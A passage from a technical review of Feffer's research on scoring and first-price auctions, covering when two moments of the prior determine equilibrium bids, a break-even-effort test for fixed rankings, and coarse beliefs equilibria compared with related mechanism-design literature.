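This is Feffer's Proposition 3, and together with the two-moment formula it gives the dichotomy in Theorem 1. A finite number of moments is enough only if the ranking is fixed, in which case two are enough. Feffer's test on break-even contracts lets a buyer tell whether a scoring rule fixes the ranking, and therefore how much the sellers have to find out.

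The proof does not depend on how far the boundary moves. In the example it moves by only 0.0015, yet even a million moments would not determine A's exact equilibrium bid under every prior. But Feffer's result concerns exactly optimal bids and does not quantify what a seller would lose by treating the ranking as fixed and using two moments. In a case like this one the loss is probably very small, since few rivals would be on the wrong side of the boundary.

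### What the proof assumes

"For the sake of tractability", Feffer assumes that two functions are differentiable. The first turns a type's moments into its bid. If it weren't differentiable, the weights in ψ might not exist. The second gives a seller's equilibrium score as a function of its fixed cost. Feffer uses this second assumption to convert the distribution of scores into a distribution of equivalent fixed costs in Proposition 2, and a change in a score into a change in an equivalent fixed cost in Lemma 1. The matrix argument also needs the boundary to move continuously from one prior to another, so that there are enough distinct positions to choose from.

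The assumption about the function that turns moments into bids could be weaker. Any shift of probability that leaves all n moments unchanged must leave the bid unchanged, however irregular that function is. If the equilibrium bid responds smoothly to the prior, this alone forces ψ to be a mixture of ζ₁, …, ζₙ, and the rest of the proof goes through. The proof therefore has to exclude bids that jump when the prior changes slightly, but not strange ways of encoding information in a few numbers.

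Feffer's two-moment formula relies more heavily on the cost function, because it needs a private fixed cost separate from the cost of quality, so that each seller has counterparts that differ from it only in fixed cost. In the model of *Beyond Quasilinearity*, each seller has one private number, which can also affect the cost of quality. Hanazono and colleagues find that the seller with the lowest type wins both first-score and second-score auctions under the price-quality ratio, so the ranking is also fixed in that model. But a seller there may have no counterpart with the same cost of quality and a different fixed cost, so the formula doesn't automatically carry over.

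### More than one rival

Feffer's formal results are for two sellers, but a seller facing several rivals only needs to beat the strongest of them. In a first-price auction, competing against N rivals with independent values from a distribution with density g and distribution function G is the same as competing against one rival whose value has the density

N · G(v)^(N−1) · g(v),

which is the density of the highest of N values. (Feffer's 2024 text prints this as N·g^(N−1), which is a slip.) With two rivals and uniform values, the highest rival value has the distribution function v². A bidder with value 0.6 therefore bids 0.40, exactly as against a single rival drawn from F(v) = v².

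The same reasoning applies to scoring auctions. Suppose seller C faces two rivals whose products mf are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. C wins only when both products are above 0.8, and the lower one then averages about 0.867. C bids as if its fixed cost were 0.433 instead of 0.45, and its price per unit of quality falls from 1.90 to 1.86.

The two moments are now averages over the strongest rival's type rather than an individual firm's type. Feffer suggests that, when the ranking is fixed, a researcher could estimate them by repeatedly drawing sets of rivals from a sample of firms, keeping the strongest firm in each set, and averaging over those firms. When the ranking isn't fixed, the researcher would need to know the prior to identify the strongest firm in each set. The number of bidders can also change the ranking, because an extra rival makes competition tougher, much as a different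 prior does.

The change in what gets averaged is more than a technicality. With two rivals, the first-price bid is

b(v) = v − ∫₀ᵛ F(x)² dx / F(v)²,

and squaring F means that no finite number of averages over individual firms can determine it. When F(x) = xᵏ, the bid's response to probability added at a value τ below v contains the term τ^(k+1). Different priors therefore call for different powers of τ, and no finite list of functions can supply them all. A bidder who knows how the stronger of two randomly chosen rivals is distributed needs just two averages, while one who knows only averages over single firms needs infinitely many.

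Equal risk aversion has the same effect with only one rival. If each bidder's utility is the square root of profit, each bids against one rival exactly as a risk-neutral bidder would against two. The ranking is still fixed, but no finite number of moments of the prior determines the bids. Feffer's equivalence between a fixed ranking and bids determined by two moments therefore relies on sellers being risk-neutral.

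## How can a buyer tell from the scoring rule whether the ranking is fixed?

A buyer chooses the scoring rule but not the prior. With Feffer's Proposition 4, the buyer can test whether the ranking is fixed using only the rule and the form of sellers' costs, without solving for an equilibrium. A seller's cost of delivering quality q is mq^η + f, where f is the fixed cost and Feffer calls q^η effort. The ranking in a first-score auction is fixed if and only if, for every m, the effort in a seller's break-even contract is linear in f.

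Linear means that the graph of effort against fixed cost is a straight line, which can be flat and need not pass through zero. Its slope and height can differ from one m to another. The test appears in the 2024 version of the paper, and the abstract of Feffer's revision describes an "equilibrium-free test" for the same property.

To apply this test, a buyer can fix m, pick several equally spaced values of f, and find the best-scoring contract that just covers the seller's costs at each value. The effort in these break-even contracts should also change in equal steps. Under the earlier quality discount rule, a seller with m = 1 has a break-even effort of 0.111 when f is 1, 0.150 when f is 1.1 and 0.208 when f is 1.2. Effort rises by about 0.04 in the first step and about 0.06 in the second, so the rule fails the test.

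### Why a fixed ranking requires a straight line

Feffer compares the first-score auction with the second-score auction, where sellers bid their break-even contracts and the ranking never depends on the prior. If the first-score ranking is the same under every prior, it must match the second-score ranking. Intuitively, very fierce competition leaves sellers almost no room to shade, so their first-score bids approach their break-even bids, and a fixed ranking must hold in that case too.

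The proof assumes, for contradiction, that two sellers have the same break-even score but the first always beats the second in the first-score auction. Under a prior that places nearly all rivals between the two in the ranking, the first seller wins almost every time and the second almost never. The first seller makes a profit at the score it bids, and the second could too, because their break-even scores are the same. The second would therefore gain by bidding that score, which contradicts equilibrium. So sellers with the same break-even score must tie in the first-score auction. Between two sellers with the same m, the one with the lower f wins in both formats, so the two rankings agree throughout.

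Each seller therefore has the same chance of winning in both auctions. By the envelope theorem, a small increase in a seller's fixed cost f lowers its expected profit by that increase times its chance of winning, because its bid was already the best one and a small adjustment gains almost nothing. The weakest type earns nothing in either auction, and expected profit grows at the same rate in both as f falls, so every type expects the same profit in both.

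The same reasoning applies to m. A small increase in m lowers expected profit by that increase times the seller's expected effort, counting effort as zero when the seller loses. Since expected profits are equal for all types, expected efforts and expected payments must be equal too.

This gives Feffer's Theorem 2. A first-score auction needs only two moments if and only if, under every prior, it gives each type of seller the same expected outcomes as the second-score auction with the same rule. The converse holds because a higher-ranked seller has a higher chance of winning in both auctions. If each type's chance of winning is the same in both, the rankings are the same too, and the second-score ranking doesn't depend on the prior.

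The last step compares how the two auctions arrive at the same expected effort. In a first-score auction, a seller acts as if its fixed cost were the average of its weaker rivals' equivalent fixed costs, and provides the break-even effort for that average. In a second-score auction, the winner matches the score of the rival it actually met, so it provides the break-even effort for that rival's equivalent fixed cost, and its expected effort is the average of these break-even efforts.

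Jensen's inequality implies that the effort at the average is lower than the average of the efforts if the graph curves upwards, and higher if it curves downwards. The two can be equal under every prior only if the graph is straight. Feffer uses this converse of Jensen's inequality.

Suppose a seller has m = 1 and f just below 1 under the quality discount rule, and that half the rivals it beats have an equivalent fixed cost close to 1 and the other half close to 1.2. In the second-score auction, its effort when it wins averages 0.159. If the first-score auction ranked sellers the same way, the seller would imitate a fixed cost of 1.1 in that auction and provide an effort of 0.150. The two efforts would be equal if the ranking were fixed, so the ranking under this rule cannot be fixed.

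### Why a straight line is enough

Feffer's 2024 appendix proves that a fixed ranking requires linear effort, but does not write out the converse, that linear effort guarantees a fixed ranking. A short calculation proves the converse and gives a single number that ranks the sellers.

Let v(s, m) be the most that a seller can earn at score s before paying its fixed cost. By the envelope theorem, a small increase in m lowers v at a rate equal to the effort in the seller's best contract at s. A seller whose fixed cost happened to equal v(s, m) would break even at s, so this effort is also the break-even effort for a fixed cost of v(s, m). If break-even effort is a(m) + c(m)·f, then

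∂v/∂m = −a(m) − c(m)·v.

For each score, this is a linear differential equation in m. Choose a reference value m₀ and let α(m) be the exponential of the integral of c from m₀ to m. The derivative of α(m)·v with respect to m is then −α(m)·a(m), because the terms in c cancel. That derivative does not involve the score, so integrating it gives

v(s, m) = [A(s) − β(m)] / α(m),

where A(s) = v(s, m₀) and β(m) is the integral of α·a from m₀ to m. Subtracting the fixed cost gives the seller's profit if it wins:

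v(s, m) − f = [A(s) − κ] / α(m), where κ = β(m) + α(m)·f.

The factor α(m) is positive and does not depend on the bid. Dividing by it rescales a seller's profits without changing which bid is best. Feffer and Tokarski use the same principle to compare different mechanisms: multiplying a type's payoffs by a positive number leaves its preferences over actions unchanged. The seller therefore chooses s to maximise

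(A(s) − κ) × (the probability that s wins).

This is the problem a seller with cost κ faces in a first-price auction on price alone, with A(s) acting as the price because it rises as the score becomes less competitive. The seller with the lowest κ wins under every prior. Each seller bids the score at which A(s) equals the average of the rival's κ, given that the rival's κ is higher than the seller's own. To find the contract to offer, the seller subtracts β(m) from this average and divides the result by α(m). This gives the fixed cost to imitate, and the seller offers the break-even contract for that fixed cost.

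If two sellers have the same κ, one's profit is a constant multiple of the other's, so they bid the same score, as in the 2013 result of Hanazono and colleagues. Hanazono and colleagues also note that the same seller wins in both auction formats when profits have this structure.

The graph has to be straight over every fixed cost that sellers have or might imitate. A graph that is straight for f between 0.5 and 1 but bends at 1.1 isn't good enough if some sellers bid as if their fixed cost were 1.1.

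### Quasilinear and ratio rules

Feffer's Corollary 2 applies the test to the three families of rules. Quasilinear rules pass because the best quality depends only on m, so the graph of effort against f is flat. For these rules, α(m) is 1 and κ is the seller's net cost, or pseudotype, which equals f − 1/(4m) for the rule p − q with η = 2.

Under the price-quality ratio, a seller with η above 1 breaks even at the effort e that minimises (me + f)/e^(1/η). The solution is

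e = f / ((η − 1)m).

This is a straight line through zero. It means that at break-even, every seller spends 1/(η − 1) times its fixed cost on quality. With η = 2, for example, it spends as much on quality as on the basic version. Here a(m) is zero and c(m) is 1/((η − 1)m), so if m₀ = 1, then α(m) = m^(1/(η−1)) and

κ = f · m^(1/(η−1)).

For η = 2 this is the product mf from the earlier examples, and for η = 3 it is f√m. The exponent can affect who wins. When η is 2, a seller with m = 4 and f = 1 loses to one with m = 2 and f = 1.5, because the first seller's κ is higher, at 4 against 3. When η is 3, the first seller wins, because its κ is lower, at 2 against 2.12. The prior never changes the ranking under this rule, but a buyer can't work out the ranking without knowing how steeply the cost of quality rises.

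Suppose η = 2 and the rival's κ is uniform between 2 and 6. A seller with m = 4 and f = 1 has κ = 4, and the rivals it beats have an average κ of 5. Dividing by m gives an imitated fixed cost of 1.25. At break-even, a seller with that fixed cost would spend another 1.25 on quality, so the price is 2.5. The effort is 1.25/4 = 0.3125, and the quality is its square root, about 0.559. The seller's true cost is 2.25, so it earns 0.25 if it wins. It wins half the time.

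Its expected profit is 0.125. If it imitated a type with a fixed cost of 1.125, it would win three quarters of the time but earn only 0.125 per win, so its expected profit would fall to about 0.094. If it imitated a type with a fixed cost of 1.375, it would earn 0.375 per win but win only a quarter of the time, so its expected profit would also be about 0.094.

The same test applies to small changes to a rule. In the 2025 version of *Beyond Quasilinearity*, Hanazono and colleagues consider scoring bids by (p − t)/q, which has the same effect as paying the winner a fixed subsidy t under the ordinary ratio rule. They show that a small positive t lowers the price-to-quality ratio the buyer gets in a second-score auction when higher-cost sellers also have a higher marginal cost of quality.

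Under Feffer's cost function, this rule passes for any t below every seller's fixed cost. With η = 2, κ becomes m(f − t), so the subsidy favours sellers with high m and low f. Without the subsidy, a seller with m = 4 and f = 1 has κ = 4 and loses to one with m = 3 and f = 1.3, whose κ is 3.9. With t = 0.5, the first seller wins because its κ is 2 and the other's is 2.4. The ranking is fixed for each t, but the buyer can change the winner by choosing t.

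### Changing how quality earns points

A buyer who divides price by quality still has to decide how to measure quality. As Hanazono and colleagues point out, dividing the price by some increasing function V(q) is the same as using the ordinary ratio rule with quality redefined as V(q). For example, if the rule is p/q^a, let Q = q^a. Feffer's cost function becomes mQ^(η/a) + f, which has the same form with η/a in place of η. The rule therefore passes for any positive a below η, with

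κ = f · m^(a/(η−a)).

If a is η or more, every seller prefers the maximum quality, which Feffer's assumptions exclude.

Adding a constant to quality has a different result. Suppose a buyer awards points for meeting the basic specification as well as for improving on it, and scores bids by p/(c + q) with c above 0. For η = 2, break-even effort is

(√(c² + f/m) − c)²,

which is not linear in f. The rule fails, and the prior can affect who wins.

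When c = 1, the basic version earns as many points as the greatest possible improvement. Suppose one seller has m = 1 and f = 1.25 and breaks even at a score of 1, while another has m = 2 and f = 1.13 and breaks even at 1.004. The lower score wins, so the first seller wins in a second-score auction, and also in a first-score auction if competition is strong enough. In a first-score auction with weak competition, where the rival's score is spread evenly up to 2, the second seller wins with a bid of about 1.514 against the first seller's 1.519 or so.

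The buyer could reward the basic version without this problem by adding the constant to effort instead of quality. With η = 2, dividing the price by √(w + q²) gives a break-even effort of f/m − 2w, which is linear in f, as long as this value is positive. More generally, among smooth rules that divide the price by a function of quality, only those that divide by a multiple of (w + q^η)^b, with b between 0 and 1, pass. The rule p/q^a is the case where w = 0 and b = a/η.

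Doubling both the score s and m doubles a seller's revenue and cost of quality, so the best quality depends only on s/m. Under such a rule, V(q) is also the rate at which v rises with the score. The formula for v requires that rate to be a function of s divided by a function of m. A smooth function of s/m has this form only if it is a power of s/m, and working back from that power gives the formula for V.

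These results depend on the cost function as much as on the rule. Price divided by c + q fails if improving on the basic version costs mq^η. The same rule would pass if costs were m(c + q)^η + f, so that even the basic version took some effort. A buyer who knows only the rule therefore cannot tell whether it passes. Quasilinear rules avoid this problem because a seller's net cost is a single number whatever form its cost function takes.

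### Limits on quality

Caps on quality points can also change the ranking. Feffer's conditions, adapted from the 2016 paper by Hanazono and colleagues, are meant to keep every seller's best quality strictly between the minimum and the maximum. If a cap binds, the ratio rule no longer passes the test, because break-even effort rises with fixed cost until it reaches the maximum and then stays there, which puts a kink in the graph.

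Suppose η = 2 and quality cannot exceed 1. One seller has m = 1 and f = 0.92, and another has m = 3 and f = 0.30. Their products mf are 0.92 and 0.90, so without a cap the second seller would always win. With the cap, the first seller offers the maximum quality once the price per unit of quality reaches 2.

| Ratio that each seller bids | m = 1, f = 0.92 | m = 3, f = 0.30 | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
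| Weak competition | 2.96 | 3.06 | m = 1 |
| Fierce competition | 2.02 | 2.00 | m = 3 |

In the first row, the rival's ratio is spread evenly up to 4. In the second, it is distributed like the lowest of 20 draws from that distribution. At high ratios, the first seller cannot supply more units when the price per unit rises, so it gains less from shading and bids more competitively.

The test doesn't measure how much a failure matters. Under the quality discount rule, the second step in effort was almost 50% larger than the first, yet in the earlier example the prior could change the winner only within a range of about 1% of one seller's fixed cost. To find out how often the ranking would change, a buyer has to specify a range of priors and compute the equilibria, which the test was meant to avoid.

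### Does the buyer get the same result from both formats?

Theorem 2 seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a buyer using the price-quality ratio expects to pay more per unit of quality in a first-score auction than in a second-score auction. In *Beyond Quasilinearity*, Hanazono and colleagues conclude that a buyer who wants to minimise this ratio should prefer the second-score format. Feffer says the two formats give the same expected outcomes under this rule.

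Both results are correct, because Feffer's theorem concerns sellers' chance of winning and their expected effort, payment and profit. It does not establish that expected scores or quality are equal. In the worked example with m = 4 and f = 1, the seller delivers the same contract whenever it wins the first-score auction. In the second-score auction, its contract depends on the rival's κ, which can lie anywhere between 4 and 6 when the seller wins. If the rival's value is κ′, the seller receives a price of κ′/2, provides an effort of κ′/16, and delivers at a ratio of 2√κ′.

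| Average when this seller wins | First-score | Second-score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Effort | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| Profit | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Quality | 0.5590 | 0.5581 |
| Price divided by quality | 4.472 | 4.465 |

Price, effort and profit are linear in κ′, so their averages depend only on the average of κ′. Quality and the ratio of price to quality depend on the square root of κ′, and the average of a square root is below the square root of the average. By the same argument, expected quality under Feffer's cost function is higher in the first-score auction for any η above 1, because quality is effort to the power 1/η.

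Hanazono and colleagues work out a case with costs of q^a + θ, where a is at least 2 and θ is the seller's private information. This is Feffer's cost function with m = 1 for every seller. They find that the expected price is the same in both formats and that expected quality is higher in the first-score auction, which agrees with the table.

The first-score auction has the same average price as the second-score auction and a higher average quality, yet a worse average ratio of price to quality, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of two averages. If the seller in the table won many such contracts, the buyer would pay 4.472 per unit of quality overall in the first-score format and 4.480 in the second-score format. Hanazono and colleagues therefore say that the first-score auction can be better for a buyer who wants more quality for less money and isn't trying to minimise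 the ratio on each contract.

The comparison of average scores also depends on how the buyer writes the score. If the buyer ranked bids by the square of p/q, the bids and winners would be the same, but the average score would be 20 in both formats. Hanazono and colleagues therefore warn in the 2016 paper that a score is only an ordinal measure. They find that when the score is linear in price, the expected score is never higher in the second-score auction, and is the same in both formats only under quasilinear rules. Comparing expected scores is thus a poor test for a fixed ranking, since the ratio rule has a fixed ranking but unequal expected scores.

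*Beyond Quasilinearity* also uses a different cost model, in which each seller has a single private number. In that model, the ratio rule fixes the ranking whether or not break-even effort is linear. Suppose costs are q^a + bq + θ, with a above 2 and only θ varying across sellers. Hanazono and colleagues find that the expected price is higher in the first-score auction if b is positive and lower if b is negative. Sellers' expected profits are still equal in the two formats, because θ acts as a fixed cost and each type has the same chance of winning in both. But expected spending on quality differs, so the expected price differs by the same amount.

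The ranking is fixed in that example even though the break-even cost of quality is not linear in θ. Feffer's proof that a fixed ranking requires linearity assumes that sellers differ privately in both m and f. If a buyer knows that all the sellers face the same cost of improving quality and differ only in their fixed costs, a rule that fails the test can still rank them in the same order under every prior.

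## Does a fixed ranking let bidders manage without a common prior?

The two-moment theorem says that when sellers share a prior, each seller's equilibrium bid depends on only two averages over it. But a seller who knew only those averages, and not what its rival believed, might still not know what to bid. Feffer therefore drops the common prior, adds a research stage before the auction, and asks when the research is enough.

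### The research stage

Both sellers draw their types from a true distribution g₀ that neither knows. Each seller learns its own type, privately chooses a finite list of moments, learns their exact values under g₀, and then bids. It never sees which moments its rival chose or their values.

Feffer calls the set of things sellers could learn the "information technology" and assumes it is common knowledge. Each option in the set sorts the possible distributions into groups. A seller that picks an option learns which group contains g₀, but not which distribution in that group is g₀. If sellers learn moments, for example, each group consists of all the distributions with the same values for the chosen moments.

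A strategy specifies which moments each type learns and what it bids after every possible result. In a coarse beliefs equilibrium, no seller can earn more by changing its strategy while its rival's stays fixed, whatever the seller believes about the true distribution. The bid must therefore be best under every belief that fits what the seller has learned.

Suppose a first-price bidder with value 0.6 learns that the rival's value is below 0.6 with probability 0.60, and that the rival's value averages 0.18 if values above 0.6 count as zero. The uniform distribution fits these facts. So does a distribution that bunches 60% of rivals tightly around 0.3 and puts nearly all the others above 0.6. A rival with value 0.5, who has done the same kind of research, bids 0.25 under the uniform distribution and almost 0.30 under the bunched one. The bidder's best bid is 0.30 under both, so the bidder can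 choose it without knowing which distribution is correct. A bid of 0.28 would do almost as well under the uniform distribution but would hardly ever win under the bunched one.

If the bidder's research had instead revealed only the mean and range of rivals' values, for example, no single bid would be best under every distribution with that mean and range.

### When the research is enough

A type's common-prior bid at g is its equilibrium bid when everyone knows that the distribution is g. A coarse beliefs equilibrium exists if and only if sellers can choose their research so that each type's common-prior bid is the same at all the distributions that type cannot tell apart (Feffer, Theorem 3). Each type makes that bid in equilibrium.

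The proof doesn't have to treat beliefs about beliefs separately, because once a seller knows its rival's strategy, any belief about g₀ determines what the seller should think each type of rival has learned.

Suppose the strategies form a coarse beliefs equilibrium, and take a type θ and any distribution g that fits what θ has learned. θ could believe that g is the true distribution and that everyone else thinks so too. Under that belief, θ's bid must be best against the bids that rival types make when the distribution is g. The same holds for every other type, so the bids that types make at g form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the game in which g is the common prior. Feffer assumes this game has only one equilibrium, so θ's bid must be its bid in that equilibrium. If another distribution g′ also fits what θ has learned, θ bids the same at g′, so its equilibrium bid must be the same whether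 the common prior is g or g′.

For the converse, suppose that each type's common-prior bids agree across the distributions it cannot tell apart. Every type can then make its common-prior bid at the true distribution without knowing that distribution. If the rival does this, θ's best reply at any distribution is its own common-prior bid. A strategy that is best at each distribution is also best on average, under any belief about which distribution is true. θ would gain nothing from further research, because it already bids as well as it would if it knew g₀.

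The first half of the printed proof uses a seller who is certain that the distribution is g, but a footnote allows only beliefs that spread probability over a range of distributions. This mismatch is easy to repair if strategies and payoffs vary continuously with the distribution, because a seller whose initial belief is concentrated closely enough around g would also want to depart from any strategy that is not best at g.

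The sellers can therefore hold very different beliefs about their industry, and both can be wrong, yet they bid exactly as they would if g₀ were common knowledge. Feffer compares this to Hayek's argument that markets use knowledge scattered among many people. No single type learns the whole distribution, but in Feffer's account the types together know all of it. This is true of a first-price auction, where each type learns what share of values lie below its own. Under the price-quality ratio with η = 2, all the types together would learn only how the product mf is distributed, which does not determine the separate distributions of m and f. Also, only two sellers take part in any one auction, so hardly any of this research would happen.

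### From no research to full knowledge

The table shows which auctions have a coarse beliefs equilibrium, depending on how much bidders can learn.

| What each bidder can learn | Second-score | All-pay, price only | First-score, fixed ranking | First-score, changing ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Yes | No | No | No |
| One moment | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Any finite number of moments from two up | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
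| The whole distribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If bidders can learn nothing, their bids must be best under every belief about the distribution, which Feffer calls a robust equilibrium. If they could learn everything, the definition would reduce to ordinary equilibrium with a common prior, so Feffer excludes that case. (The abstract of Feffer's revised paper uses "robust equilibria" more broadly, for the equilibria that sellers can reach after limited research.)

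Corollary 4 covers the two first-score columns. No scoring rule has a coarse beliefs equilibrium when sellers can learn at most one moment. If a rule has such an equilibrium when sellers can learn some finite number of moments, it also has one when they can learn two. The 2024 text gives the condition for this second part as k > 2, where k is the number of moments. It should be k ≥ 2, because a fixed ranking already lets every seller work out its bid from two moments.

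### What sellers still have to know

Feffer argues that common knowledge of the information technology is a much weaker requirement than a common prior. But a seller must also know the ranking before it can start its research, because its two moments are averages over the types it beats. Feffer answers that a fixed ranking always matches the order of break-even scores, which a seller can work out from the scoring rule and the cost function.

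That still requires the right cost function. Under the price-quality ratio, the ranking depends on η, so a seller that was wrong about η would average over the wrong firms. The sellers also have to know that they come from the same population, since even a first-price auction on price alone can lose its fixed ranking when sellers come from different populations.

Each seller must also be right about its rival's strategy. In Feffer's words, a seller "will simply know that his opponent is collecting and using information intelligently". I think this understates the requirement, because the rival must have found the right moments and computed the equilibrium bid from them. The players that Dekel and colleagues studied might learn a rival's strategy from experience, but Feffer's sellers bid too rarely for that, so they would have to work it out by reasoning. This is at least feasible when the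 ranking is fixed, because the rival's problem has the same form as their own.

The research is harder to buy because each type needs its own pair of moments, so a consultant could not sell the same two numbers to a whole industry. A seller's request would also reveal its costs. Under the ratio rule with η = 2, for example, a firm that asks how many rivals have a product mf above 0.8 presumably has a product of 0.8 itself. The model avoids this problem by keeping each seller's choice private.

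The model assumes that sellers learn moments exactly, and the equilibrium concept, taken literally, cannot accommodate sampling noise. Every distribution in the model gives every region of types some chance of occurring, so a finite sample of firms can't rule out any distribution. Every belief about the distribution then remains possible, just as if the seller had learned nothing, and in that case no first-score auction has a coarse beliefs equilibrium.

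Noise can also change the ranking. Suppose two first-price bidders with values 0.60 and 0.58 each sample 100 rival values from the uniform distribution, and each bids the average of the sampled values below their own. If they knew the distribution exactly, they would bid 0.30 and 0.29. Sampling error typically moves each bid by about 0.02, so the bidder with the lower value bids more over a third of the time.

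Feffer also assumes that types are independent once the distribution is given. A seller can still draw conclusions about the industry from its own costs. If they are high, for instance, it may suspect that costs are high everywhere. This doesn't change the seller's bid in a coarse beliefs equilibrium, because that bid is best under every distribution that fits the seller's moments.

Correlation that remains once the distribution is known is a bigger problem. In a first-price auction with correlated values, a rival with value 0.5 faces a different distribution of competing values than a bidder with value 0.6 does. The bidder has to know how rivals' values are distributed given the bidder's own value, and also the distribution each weaker rival faces, since that affects how the rival bids. Under independence, every type faces the same distribution, so a bidder who knows it also knows what every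 rival faces. With correlation, two averages are generally not enough, even where the higher value always wins.

### Knowing preferences but not beliefs

Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, relax a different part of the common prior assumption. Each agent has a first-order belief, which is a complete probability distribution over the others' preferences. This belief need not be correct or shared, and agents don't have to think about what the others believe.

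A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Börgers and Li call a mechanism strategically simple if an agent can always find a best choice using only a first-order belief and the certainty that no other agent plays a weakly dominated strategy.

One of their examples is a price cap. The designer sets a maximum price, the seller may lower it, and the buyer then accepts or refuses. Suppose the cap is 0.7 and a seller with cost 0.2 believes the buyer's value is uniform on [0, 1]. A price of 0.7 would earn the seller 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 on average, while a price of 0.6 would earn 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the highest average profit possible. The seller therefore lowers the price to 0.6, and a buyer with value 0.65 can trade. The buyer needs no beliefs to decide whether to accept, so the seller needs beliefs only about the buyer's value, not about what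 the buyer believes.

A double auction, in which buyer and seller name prices at the same time, is not strategically simple. The seller wants to ask just under the buyer's offer, but that offer depends on what the buyer expects the seller to ask, and so on.

Börgers and Li prove that, if agents could have a wide enough range of preferences and beliefs, a mechanism is strategically simple exactly when it always has a "local dictator". That is, for any given preferences, one agent's choice settles the outcome once everyone discards their weakly dominated strategies. If two agents' remaining choices both mattered, each might have to guess what the other would do. In trade between one buyer and one seller, the only strategically simple mechanisms are those in which one side proposes a price from a permitted list, or refuses to trade, and the other side accepts or rejects that price.

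The first-price auction is not strategically simple. Suppose a bidder with value 0.6 believes the rival's value is uniform on [0, 1]. If the rival bids half their value, the best bid is 0.30. If the rival bids a fifth of their value, the best bid is 0.20, which always wins. Neither strategy is weakly dominated, so the bidder has to form a view about which one the rival uses. Yet this auction has a coarse beliefs equilibrium with two moments.

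The price cap is the opposite case. If the seller may name any price up to the cap, the best price depends on the density of buyers' values at that price, which no finite number of moments determines. So neither property implies the other. Börgers and Li's agents need little strategic reasoning, though they may need to know a great deal about preferences. Feffer's sellers need few facts but must rely on the rival to play its equilibrium strategy.

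Börgers and Li suggest that strategically simple auctions would be worth studying. Their theorem applies only if agents could have many different attitudes to risk and could believe that the others' preferences are correlated, so it doesn't cover the standard auction model.

### Facts that the designer relies on

In *Incentive Compatibility and Belief Restrictions* (Ollár and Penta, 2024), the designer decides which facts about the agents' beliefs to rely on, whereas Feffer's sellers choose which facts to learn. The paper represents these facts by a set of possible beliefs for each type. If the set contains every belief, the designer assumes nothing about beliefs, and if it contains just one, the model is the standard Bayesian one. The paper also extends revenue equivalence to cases in between. If the sets for all of an agent's types share at least one belief, the allocation rule determines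 the agent's expected payments up to a constant.

Ollár and Penta (2017), in *Full Implementation and Belief Restrictions*, use such information to eliminate unwanted equilibria. A mechanism may have equilibria besides truthful reporting, in which agents misreport because they expect others to. The designer adjusts the payments so that each agent responds less to the others' reports. According to their 2014 draft, the designer only needs certain moments of the type distribution to be common knowledge, and these could be estimated from past data on the mechanism. In their approach, everyone knows the same moments and the designer builds them into the rules, whereas Feffer's sellers each use their own moments under fixed rules.

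In Ollár and Penta's (2023) *A Network Solution to Robust Implementation*, agents share only the belief that the others' types all have the same distribution, without needing to know that distribution or any of its moments. In one example, three agents decide how much of a public good to provide, and each agent's benefit depends partly on the others' types. The usual payments make truthful reporting an ex post equilibrium. But agent 1 does best to understate by 0.09 when expecting agent 2 to overstate by 0.1, and to overstate by 0.05 when expecting agent 3 to overstate by 0.1. Agent 3's best response to an error by agent 2 is an error 1.6 times as large, so misreports can amplify one another.

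The remedy uses the same kind of bonus as the earlier example with bidders A, B and C, which is an agent's report times the difference between the other two reports. The designer can choose a multiple of this bonus that makes each agent respond to only one of the others. Agent 1's responses of 0.9 and −0.5 then combine into a single response of 0.4, agent 2's into 0.6 and agent 3's into 0.8. Every response is now smaller than the error that causes it, so repeated reasoning about the others' reports rules out everything but truthful reports.

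This approach needs at least three agents because it assumes each agent believes the others are like one another. In Feffer's model, each agent has only one rival, so there is no second rival to compare it with.

Bidders can also keep a fixed ranking without learning the right moments, if they are cautious enough. *Worst-Case Equilibria in First-Price Auctions* (Gretschko and Mass, 2024) studies bidders who know only the mean and the bounds of their rivals' values and prepare for the worst distribution that fits. A bidder who follows this strategy outbids everyone with a lower value, whichever distribution those rivals expect. But bidders with values below the mean earn nothing, and bids tend to be higher than under any other shared belief that also gives the object to the bidder with the highest value.

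## What happens when bidders' priors are wrong?

Equilibrium invariance requires bidders to share the same prior, but that prior need not be correct. The ranking of bidders therefore stays the same when they all make the same mistake. If only one bidder is mistaken, a bidder with a lower value can beat one with a higher value. Some mistakes about the distribution do not affect bids at all.

For example, suppose two bidders in a first-price auction have values drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. A bidder with the correct prior bids half their value, while one who mistakenly believes that F(v) = v² bids two thirds of their value.

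### When both bidders make the same mistake

If values are uniform but both bidders believe that F(v) = v², the bidder with the higher value still wins, but each bids two-thirds of their value instead of half. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so the seller's expected revenue is 4/9 instead of 1/3. A bidder with value 0.6 wins 60% of the time at a profit of 0.2, for an average of 0.12, compared with 0.18 if both had the correct prior. If instead the true distribution is F(v) = v² and both bidders believe that values are uniform, expected revenue falls from 0.53 to 0.40.

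In a scoring auction without a fixed ranking, a shared mistake can also change the winner. Under the earlier quality discount rule, seller B beats seller A when competition is weak but loses when it is strong. If both sellers believe competition is strong when it is weak, A wins a contract that B would have won had their beliefs been correct.

A shared mistake can mislead the seller too. If values are uniform and each bidder bids 2v/3, bids are spread evenly between 0 and 2/3. A seller who assumes that the bidders know the true distribution would conclude that they are bidding half their values, and that values run up to 4/3. The seller would rank the bidders correctly but overestimate every value by a third. In a later second-price auction, this seller would set a reserve price of 2/3 instead of 1/2 and earn 0.38 on average instead of 0.42. Aryal and Kim (2014) simulated a similar error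 in *Empirical Relevance of Ambiguity in First Price Auction Models*. When the seller wrongly assumed that bidders knew the distribution, revenue was about 3% lower.

Bidders who meet often might notice the mistake, since the bidder with value 0.6 expects to win 36% of the time but actually wins 60%. What they can learn depends on what the seller discloses. Gretschko and Mass (2024), in *Worst-case equilibria in first-price auctions*, cite Esponda's (2008) result that, with private values, the only stable outcomes are ordinary equilibria if the seller reveals the two highest bids after each auction. Other outcomes can persist when only the highest bid is revealed.

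### When only one bidder is mistaken

Suppose that only one bidder believes F(v) = v². With a value of 0.6, this bidder bids 0.40 and beats a rival with value 0.7, who bids 0.35. The mistaken bidder wins 80% of the time and earns 0.2 per win, for an average profit of 0.16, compared with 0.18 under the correct prior.

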